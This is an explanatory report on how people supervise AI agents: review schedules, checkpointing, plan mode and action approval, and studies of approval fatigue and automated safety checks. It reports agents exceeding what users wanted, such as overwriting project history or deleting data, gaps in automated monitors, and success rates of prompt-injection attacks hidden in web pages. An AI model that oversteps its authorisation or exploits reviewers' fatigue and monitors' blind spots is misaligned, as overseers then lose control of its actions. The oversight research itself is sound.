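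Huang and colleagues counted violations of rules that the agents had never received, so the result doesn't mean that the agents defied instructions. It does show why waiting for an agent to ask is a weak safeguard. An agent that is missing a goal often can't continue, so it asks, but it can keep working without knowing about a prohibition. If nobody tells the database agent that medical notes must stay in the old system, it can copy them without getting an error. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with full instructions, more tasks would have been finished, but most of the violations would have remained. People therefore need to state important restrictions in advance or block the forbidden actions.

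### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how long into a task an answer stays useful. They gave agents the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agents had noticed the gap. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data or tool to use.

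| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Online tools, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Software, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Software, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On the online-tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. Answers after the midpoint were worse than none in only some cases, although Gulati and colleagues conclude this more generally. On the software tasks, even answers at 90% helped. The samples were small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each row of results, which may explain why some agents did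 better when told late than when told at the start.

Their explanation is that an agent gradually commits itself to a guess. If 60% of its actions so far depend on the missing fact and it can't undo them, the answer is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. A late answer is more useful when the agent can undo its actions. The database agent can remove the inactive customers from the new database after copying them, but if it left them out, it can't restore them after deleting the original.

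When the models in this study could decide whether and when to ask, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may have better timing.

An agent can find some gaps only by exploring, but it should ask about its goal before it has done much work. The database agent can do both by starting with steps that change nothing, such as listing the columns, counting the inactive customers and reading a sample of the notes. It can then send its questions together and, while it waits, copy the records that don't depend on the answers.

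## Where should human review go in a long task?

An agent can ask only about problems it has noticed. If the database agent swaps the day and month in a batch without noticing, it will keep working. Someone therefore has to decide in advance where to put review checkpoints, the points at which the agent stops until a person has looked at its plan or its work. Adding checkpoints takes more of the person's time but reduces the amount of work the agent builds on each mistake.

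### The best gap between reviews

Suppose a person reviews the work every k steps and each review takes c seconds. Reviewing then takes c/k seconds per step. If each step has a chance p of an error, a stretch of k steps contains one with a probability of about pk. On average the error falls halfway through, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps, at r seconds each. That is pk × rk/2 seconds per stretch, or prk/2 per step, which makes the total per step

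c/k + prk/2.

A longer gap shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

k = √(2c/(pr)).

In the database move, a review takes 60 seconds, each step has a 2% chance of error, and redoing a step takes 30 seconds. The best gap between reviews is √200, or about 14 steps.

| When the person reviews | Reviewing, seconds per step | Redoing, seconds per step | Total |
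|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 60.0 | 0.3 | 60.3 |
| Every 7 steps | 8.6 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| Every 14 steps | 4.3 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Every 28 steps | 2.1 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Only after step 40 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 |

Reviewing twice as often as is ideal, or half as often, adds only about two seconds per step, so a rough guess at the error rate is good enough. Because of the square root, the best gap between reviews also changes slowly, and an agent has to become four times as reliable before the gap doubles to 28 steps. The gap also doubles if the company values a second of its employee's time four times as highly as a second of the agent's.

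The formula overstates the chance of an error in a long stretch and leaves out new errors that the agent makes while redoing steps. If the person also reviews every correction, the full calculation still gives 14 steps as the best gap between reviews. Reviewing at that interval takes 10.1 seconds per step, compared with 61.8 for reviewing every step and 15.3 for reviewing only at the end.

The formula's other assumptions matter more. It treats errors as independent and every step as reversible. It also assumes that a review takes the same time however many steps it covers, and that the reviewer finds every error and immediately sees where it began. Reviewers miss errors, and an agent's errors often repeat.

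### Inspections and saved states

Maintenance engineers studied the same problem long before AI agents existed. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) considers a system whose failure only an inspection can reveal. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and an unnoticed failure does more damage the longer it lasts. For a constant failure rate, the paper's approximate method gives the same square-root formula as the one for the database agent. If the rate changes over time, inspection frequency should be proportional to the square root of the rate. A person should therefore check twice as often where errors are four times as likely, such as when the agent converts the free-text "notes" field.

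Kaio and Osaki also cover inspections that miss failures. If each inspection misses a failure with probability b, the best inspection frequency rises by a factor of √((1 + b)/(1 − b)). A reviewer who misses half of the errors should look at the database every 8 steps instead of every 14. This assumes each review is an independent chance to notice the error. A reviewer who doesn't realise that the customer numbers matter will probably overlook their absence every time, and then more frequent reviews by the same person won't help. When nobody knows how likely a failure is, a schedule can instead limit the worst-case loss, and *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also solves this version of the problem.

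Computer operators use a similar rule for saving a program's state, so that a crash doesn't force them to start again. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval between saves is about

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

Young's example was an IBM computer that failed every 14.72 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save its work, so the operators should have saved about every 21 minutes. In the database example, an error rate of 2% means an average of 50 steps between errors, and putting the figures into Young's rule gives 14 steps again.

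The two rules guard against different losses, however. Young assumed that operators notice a failure at once, so the computer loses the work it did between its last save and the failure. The database agent loses the work it does between an error and the next review. Saving a copy doesn't reveal a swapped day and month, and a review that finds the swap is much less useful if the agent has no clean copy to return to. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, point out that a system needs more than one saved state when errors are found late. If the swap happens in batch 5 and a person notices it after batch 6, the copies saved after both batches contain the error, so the agent has to return to the copy saved after batch 4.

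For language-model agents, a saved state can also be worth much less than the work it preserves. Akewar and Ranjan measured this in *RippleCP* (October 2026) on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They had an agent based on GPT-5.4 recover repeatedly from the same failure, sometimes from a newly saved state and sometimes from the previous save, or from scratch if there was none. The first saved state shortened recovery by 100.0 seconds on average compared with starting from scratch. Saving a second state one step later preserved another 41.8 seconds of work but made no measurable difference to recovery time, which was 1.1 seconds longer.

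Young's rule would have valued the additional save at the full 41.8 seconds, because a conventional program repeats lost work exactly. An agent works the problem out again, which may take more or less time than before, so the r in the review formula should be the time an agent actually takes to redo a step. The agent's own ratings of importance did not help in choosing when to save. For the first saves, saving tended to help less at the steps it rated as more important, though with only ten tasks this could be chance.

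In this test, having a saved state mattered far more than choosing a better place for it. But the tasks had only three or four steps, and the first step took 74% of the time. In a 40-step move with eight similar batches, later saves would protect much more work.

### Before a step nobody can undo

Reviewing strictly every 14 steps would put reviews after steps 14 and 28, with the next due after step 42. The agent would delete the old database at step 40, before anyone had reviewed steps 29 to 39. The formula gives this result because it treats the deletion as another step that takes 30 seconds to redo.

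An irreversible action needs its own calculation. If an action has a chance q of causing a loss L, and a review beforehand catches a fraction d of the errors that would cause it, the review is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c.

Suppose that, even after the earlier reviews, the deletion has a 1% chance of losing 100 hours (360,000 seconds) of work. The average loss is then 3,600 seconds, so a 60-second review saves time on average if it catches more than 60/3,600, or about 1.7%, of the errors that would cause this loss. Reviewing one ordinary step saves at most 0.6 seconds on average.

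The quality of the review matters even though the threshold is low. A person who catches 2% of the errors still leaves an average loss of more than 3,500 seconds. If a more careful review catches 90% of them instead of 50%, it saves a further 1,440 seconds, so it is worth up to 24 extra minutes.

The order of the steps affects how many such reviews the job needs. If the agent deletes each batch from the old database after copying it, the person has to approve eight deletions. If it leaves all the deletions until the end, one approval is enough, and by then the person can check the whole copy.

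The company could also make the deletion reversible by keeping a backup for a month. If restoring the backup takes an hour, the average loss falls from 3,600 seconds to 36, so even a perfect review is no longer worthwhile if it takes 60 seconds. But the backup has to be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data. Jarmak also distinguishes an effective review from an advisory one, in which a person can record a rejection but the agent can still act. So the software should withhold permission to delete until somebody approves the deletion.

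An agent doesn't always need to stop for review before an ordinary step. Suppose it asks for review after 14 steps and the person takes five minutes to respond. If the agent waits, it loses 300 seconds. If it carries on, it completes ten more steps, but there is about a 25% chance that the earlier steps contain an error and it has to redo the new ones too, for an average loss of 74 seconds. It should therefore carry on until it reaches a step it can't undo, and then wait for the review.

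### How people check an agent's work

The simple formula leaves out the time it takes to find where an error began. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise agents, then built a fuller model. Eight participants each did five tasks with three commercial agents. The tasks were planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task but saw the other four only at the end, and they described their thinking aloud.

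Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Being able to interrupt the agent didn't solve the problem, because six still didn't know when to look. Checking every step didn't solve it either, and one participant would rather have done the task without the agent.

Most participants followed the same sequence. They first compared the final result with what they wanted (confirmation). If something looked wrong, they went through the record from the beginning to find the first bad step (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while the agent repeated the work from there (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Among the exceptions, some participants couldn't say whether a slightly more expensive but better located hotel was a mistake. In Overcooked, some noticed a bad result but never found its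 origin, because the agent had kept acting and they had expected it to correct itself.

The most common fault was that an agent's description of an action did not match what it did. In one case, the agent's list of actions included a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9, so a supervisor who read only the list would have missed the error.

Zhou and colleagues turned the sequence into a formula. If the person has verified everything up to step i and will next look after step j, the expected time still needed for reviewing and fixing is

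T(i, j) = t + P₀ × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × [D(i, m) + F + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)].

Here t is the time to confirm the result, and P₀ is the chance that all the steps since i are right. Pₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m, and the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j. D is the total time the person takes to check steps in order from i + 1 until they reach the error, F is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time to redo steps m to j. V is the expected time from a verified step onward if every later review is in the best place. A program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a review, and works backward to find the best place for each earlier review. Every step can have its own error rate and timings.

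They measured the human timings in a pilot study with ten people and set the other values from trial runs and earlier research:

| Task | Steps | Chance that a step is right | Time to redo a step | Chance of no error in the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 34% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 32% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 31% |

A simulation of an image-editing task used 10 seconds for confirmation and 3 seconds to examine each step during diagnosis. With these values, the simple formula puts a review about every five steps, or every four if r includes the diagnosis time. In the full model, reviews came after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end when each was right 99% of the time. When four steps in the middle were unusually error-prone, the reviews clustered around them.

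Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedules with random ones, in which a review was equally likely after every step. Very few reviews meant redoing a lot of work, and very many took too long, as the simple formula predicts. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of reviews. For tasks like these, choosing a sensible number of reviews matters much more than placing each one perfectly.

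### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules on 48 people from a university. Each person supervised a simulated agent in all three tasks, once with reviews at the calculated points and once with a review only at the end. The error was in the same place both times. The simulation kept the agent's speed and accuracy constant, so only the schedule differed.

Intermediate reviews cut participants' average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. The saving was 17.44% in shopping, 7.46% in image editing and 15.64% in Overcooked. Participants spent more time on confirmation in total, but diagnosis took 17% less time and redoing took 22% less. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because it covered only the latest steps. The simple formula assumes that every review takes equally long, so it somewhat understates the benefit of frequent reviews.

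Intermediate reviews helped most when the error came early, cutting the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased it by 4.5%, because the earlier reviews had found nothing and the agent had little to redo.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate reviews, seven preferred a single review at the end, and two had no preference. Most said the reviews didn't disrupt their work. But they wanted fewer reviews for tasks that seemed easy, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at them.

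The 13.54% figure probably overstates the average time saving in ordinary use, because every trial in the time comparison contained an error. By the model's figures, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those the intermediate reviews only add time. Agents have also become more reliable at short tasks since the trial runs, which favours fewer reviews. The test compared the calculated schedule only with a single review at the end, so it doesn't show that people would do worse with a simpler rule, such as one review halfway through.

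It also measured time rather than harm. Zhou and colleagues mention that some errors, such as permanently deleting something or messaging the wrong person, do damage far beyond the time needed to redo a step, but they leave compulsory reviews of such actions to future work.

### Should reviews come early?

Catching errors early saves a lot, which suggests putting reviews near the start. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that this is right under certain conditions. In their model, an agent builds something in stages and gradually drifts from what the person wants, and each of a fixed number of reviews brings it closer again. If later reviews take longer because the person has to read everything produced so far, the gaps between reviews should never shrink. If all reviews take equally long, the gaps should be equal, give or take one stage.

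In the database example, with three reviews of 60 seconds each, the last of them just before the deletion, the best places are after steps 13, 26 and 39. If a review instead takes 2.4 seconds for every step completed so far, the best places are after steps 9, 22 and 39. But the person may not need to reread everything. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a step that the person has verified stays verified, so a review covers only the new work. This is reasonable for copying batches of records, but less so for a report, where a new paragraph may contradict an old one.

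Luo and Ding tested several schedules on two tasks, each with ten stages and three reviews. Language models filled every role, including the human reviewer and the judge. The simulated reviewer had information about the intended final result, and the judge scored the work from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores.

| Reviews after stages | Web pages (10 tasks) | Literature reviews (40 papers) |
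|---|---|---|
| None | 4.36 | 3.93 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6.21 | 4.86 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 7.74 | 4.94 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 7.04 | 5.06 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 7.56 | 5.01 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6.58 | 5.05 |

Every schedule of human reviews produced much better results than no review. For literature reviews, the timing made almost no difference to quality, but the schedule with the latest reviews gave the reviewer 60% more text to read than the one with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. For web pages, spreading the three reviews out worked better than bunching them at the start or the end. The best schedule with widening gaps between reviews scored 7.74 and the nearly even one scored 7.56, a difference too small to mean much with ten tasks. The experiments therefore support spreading reviews out and not leaving them all until late, but they are weak evidence for widening the gaps.

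A better reason to review the database move early is that some errors repeat. If the agent has left out the customer numbers, it will leave them out of every batch. Finding this after the first batch rather than the third means redoing 4 steps instead of 12, which saves 240 seconds.

### What the reviews in MarkovSim corrected

In *MarkovSim* (October 2026), Lei, Chen and Zhang tied reviews to the stages of a plan. MarkovSim is an agent that builds engineering simulations, such as a calculation of how a metal bracket buckles. It asks an engineer to confirm a description of the problem and then to approve a plan. After that, it works alone, one step at a time, and consults the engineer only if it is uncertain, faces an important decision or has repeatedly failed at a step.

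Lei and colleagues ran it three times on each of six standard problems. Across the 18 runs there were 134 reviews, about seven per run. The reviewer approved the work in 79.9% of them and made corrections in the other 27. All 27 corrections concerned what the simulation was meant to represent, such as the direction of a load or the shape of a part in a drawing, rather than the software. The need for review varied greatly between problems. One problem needed no corrections in any run, while another needed three or four in every run.

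The "proxy engineer" in these reviews was an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that powered MarkovSim. A supervising agent checked the proxy's decisions. The results therefore don't show how often a human engineer would approve the work or what one would notice. The finding about intent is also partly a product of the set-up, because the proxy's role was to reply with either an approval or a correction of intent.

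People will probably still be most useful on questions of intent. MarkovSim tested each step before accepting it, and it made 117 of its 134 repairs within the step where the fault arose. A program can check whether a command ran or a part has the right number of elements, but it can't check which way the client meant the load to point unless somebody has said so. In the database move, the agent can count the copied records itself, while the person checks whether the company wants inactive customers included.

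The failures show that checking steps one at a time can miss errors. In one run, two steps were each correct alone but used different units. The conflict appeared only when the agent extracted the results, after nearly the whole model had been built. The attempted repair damaged the model and ended the run. In another run, the answer had the right size but the wrong sign, and both the agent's checks and the proxy missed the error.

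### Steps, stages or risk

Counting steps is a reasonable way to choose the number of reviews, but not their exact places. *Stage by Stage* (2026) shows the trade-off between success and time in a simulated robot whose work an AI planner reviewed every 40, 80 or 120 movements. Moving from 40 to 80 kept 95.3% of the original success rate and halved the time. Moving to 120 kept only 88.4% and saved little more time. But a review set by step count comes at the same step whatever the robot, or the database agent, is doing. A review at the 14th step of the database move would fall in the middle of batch 4, where the person would see dates in the new format beside telephone numbers in the old one.

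At the end of a stage, the person has finished work to judge. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that improves advertising models in five stages, with an engineer able to approve, change or end the work between stages. The engineer can then catch an invented code change before the agent starts a training run based on it. But some stages are much longer than others. Copying takes 32 of the 40 steps in the database plan, so a person who reviewed only completed stages would see the first mistake far too late.

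Moving reviews to the nearest natural boundary adds very little time. Reviews after the third batch, after the sixth and just before the deletion take an expected 334 seconds in all, including redone work, compared with 332 seconds for reviews after steps 13, 26 and 39. The boundaries are also good places to save the agent's state, since each saved copy then contains only complete batches.

Whether a review is compulsory should depend on the risk of the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions, and human review when an action is irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, or when the agent has low confidence. The type of action is a more reliable signal than the agent's confidence, because ordinary software can recognise a command to delete a database and block it regardless of how confident the agent is.

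Some systems already combine these signals. *FastHarness* (2026) automatically reviews a robot's actions when the task changes stage, near the site of an earlier error, when unreviewed work reaches a limit, and occasionally at random. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) has an agent review its own results after carrying out a plan, or after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. Neither paper tested how a human reviewer would cope with such a schedule. People have limited attention, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that they review less well when requests come too often.

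The database move most needs a review after step 39, before the deletion, because no other review protects against so large a loss. The formula then leaves room for about two more. If the company is confident that the agent understands the old records, these should come after the third and sixth batches. If there is more than about a 15% chance of a mistake that would repeat in every batch, they should come after the first and fifth batches instead. This adds 36 seconds to the expected time for ordinary errors but saves 240 seconds whenever the review of the first batch catches a repeated one. In that review, the person should look for anything that later batches will copy, such as the date format and the list of columns. Before the deletion, they should check that the new database contains everything the company will need from the old one.

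## Do people catch mistakes when they review plans and actions?

The formula used to find the best places for review in the database move assumes that the reviewer finds every error, but real reviewers find far fewer. In experiments from 2026, people stopped about 14% of dangerous commands, fixed 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's code, and blocked about 60% of actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. The tasks were too different for these figures to show which kind of review works best. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that planted a danger in a plan, so how well people spot one is still unknown.

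### Forms of review in current products

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let people review work before it starts and while it is under way. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan that lists which files it will change and how. The person can ask for revisions before the agent changes anything. With action approval, the agent shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or makes an edit. For the database move, plan mode would show all 40 steps in a single plan, while action approval could produce 40 prompts, with the deletion last.

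An automated check can replace most of these prompts. Claude Code's auto mode lets edits inside the project and harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a separate language model reviews everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person decides instead.

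Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it said most of its other Claude apps would follow. Users can still choose to approve each action, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include deleting a company's customer records.

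OpenAI's Codex offers a similar range, including a plan mode. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that Codex combines several approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox that restricts what the agent's commands can reach. Codex also has an automated check called Auto-review and a Full Access mode for working without one.

Developers disagree about when plan mode is worth the time. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Some gave small changes straight to the agent because planning slowed them down, and planned only for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive parts of the code. Of the 16 developers in the researchers' later experiment, eight used plan mode often or always and six used it rarely or never.

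### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. It seems to follow that people read plans more carefully. But a plan contains many actions, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If a person objected to each step of a plan 3% of the time, independently, they would reject a 16-step plan with probability

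1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

The two rates are therefore compatible with people paying equal attention to each step. People may also be right to reject few commands, since most are harmless.

People also reject plans for reasons other than danger. Felder and colleagues recorded what 16 developers objected to when they reviewed plans for new features in a bookmark manager. Each developer reviewed one plan in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another in Waypoint, a tool that displays the agent's assumptions and lets the reviewer comment on each one.

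| What the developers' comments did | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected or added something the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| Asked for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Restricted how the agent would do the work | 7 | 6 |
| Asked for clarification or more detail | 14 | 25 |
| Asked for a different presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Steered the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Endorsed part of the plan | 0 | 8 |

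In ordinary plan mode, only 7 of the 54 comments corrected or added to what the software had to do, while 12 were about how the plan looked. If rejections in Claude Code have a similar mix of reasons, people catch far fewer mistakes in plans than the 39% figure suggests.

Waypoint drew more comments about substance, but reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes, compared with 8.2. The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, although they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. All 32 programs that agents wrote from these plans passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan, so the tests couldn't show whether either kind of review helped. Felder and colleagues planted no flaws in the plans.

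In interviews, six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or just getting through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Checking afterwards is reasonable when the agent can rewrite the code, but it is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of something.

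Reading more carefully doesn't always help, because a plan may leave out the fact that makes it wrong. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The agent had missed the restriction, which was deep in another team's documentation. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell from "copy the records" that the old customer numbers matter.

### Trusting a plausible plan

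*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans, including some that were flawed but not dangerous. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very old OpenAI model. Some participants could edit its plans, some could correct its actions during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

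The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when nobody could intervene at either stage.

| Task | Quality of the plan | People who trusted it | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
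| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the currency plan, which always failed, about as often as the flight plan, which almost always worked. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so the agent always left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this limit, but the plan still read like a sensible list of instructions. People had better reason to trust the credit card plan, because the agent usually succeeded despite that plan's flaw.

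Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help. Success on the currency task rose from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But the edits made all three correct plans worse on average, and success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when nobody could correct the agent during execution. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one.

In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error that reviewing the plan could not have caught. Letting people correct the agent's actions raised success from 6% to 23%, but most of the errors remained. Across all six tasks, neither reviewing plans nor correcting actions had a consistent effect on success, and both made the work more demanding for the person. He and colleagues conclude that involvement should vary to suit the task and the user.

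Newer models write better plans, so the failure rates are out of date. People may now find it even harder to tell a good plan from a merely plausible one, since a more capable model's mistakes are likely to be harder to see.

### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic tested action approval on a much larger scale. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

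The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them closely. One practitioner in Felder and colleagues' study said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Part of the drop may be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

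There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to professional developers at work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a disaster wouldn't have destroyed anything they cared about. Also, Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it published the results to explain why it was changing the default. However, its data on ordinary use suggest that many customers don't read prompts closely either. Customers approve 97% of prompts, and 62% have turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

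Other evidence also suggests that people treat commands less carefully than code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code didn't necessarily do the same for the actions it asked to take. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also reported approving actions without close review more often.

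Approval fatigue affects which steps a company should ask a person to approve. If a person approved every step of the database move, the request to delete the original would come after 39 others that were probably harmless. The person would be more likely to read it carefully if it were the only request. A review before the deletion is worth the 60 seconds it takes even if it catches only 5% of the mistakes, but most of the risk would remain.

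The prompt may also show too little. Anthropic's planted commands could be recognized as dangerous just by reading them, but the command to delete the old database looks the same whether the new copy is complete or missing its customer numbers. The person needs to see the state of the copy as well as the command.

### How people supervise as they gain experience

Users of Claude Code tend to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks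 wrong.

Stepping in works only if the person is watching the agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents by configuring them, planning with them, monitoring them and reviewing their work afterwards. Felder and colleagues point out that these developers rarely monitored agents live. The developers also sometimes treated a plan as a substitute for the finished work, reviewing the code less because they assumed the agent had followed the plan. A higher rate of interruptions doesn't show how many errors people noticed, or how many they missed while doing something else.

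On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches.

Anthropic also judged that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, were irreversible. This suggests that a company could ask people to approve every irreversible action without wearing them out. But Anthropic had to judge each action without seeing how it combined with others. An agent that deletes both the old database and its backup loses the records, but each deletion could look harmless by itself because the records could be restored from the other copy.

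### What an automated check catches

In the test with 1,053 testers, human review added almost nothing to auto mode, the automated check. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. They were therefore less likely to stop a dangerous command when auto mode had missed it, which is when a second reviewer matters most. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

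A check can also block actions it should allow, which this comparison didn't measure. In an earlier evaluation on 10,000 actual tool calls by Anthropic's employees, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases, the true miss rate could be quite different.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who told Claude to clean up a proposed code change hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could happen with the database agent if an employee who only wanted a working copy told it to "move" the customer records, which might seem to authorise deleting the originals.

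Auto mode's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, and the results because they might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. This is a sensible defence, but without the results, the check can't determine whether the new database matches the old one. Somebody else has to judge whether the copy is good enough, even if the check can tell that the user authorised the deletion.

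Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

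The check in Codex has had less public testing. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack both products with instructions hidden in web pages and other material the agents read. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is weak evidence about Anthropic's check, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with no check. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the results for Codex may have changed.

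### Deciding in advance or being asked each time

People could avoid approval fatigue by setting rules before the agent starts, such as never letting it delete anything. In August 2026, Yan compared this approach with action approval and automated review. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Its tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

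One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had already allowed 8 of the 18 actions, and people decided the other 10. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time, including setting rules |
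|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who had to review every action approved only 40% of the same requests. Yan's study can't explain this difference, but perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions.

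For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions without interfering with any necessary one. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was understandable because they couldn't know what the agent would later request. But the final protection then depends on the same person, who may later approve a request without much thought.

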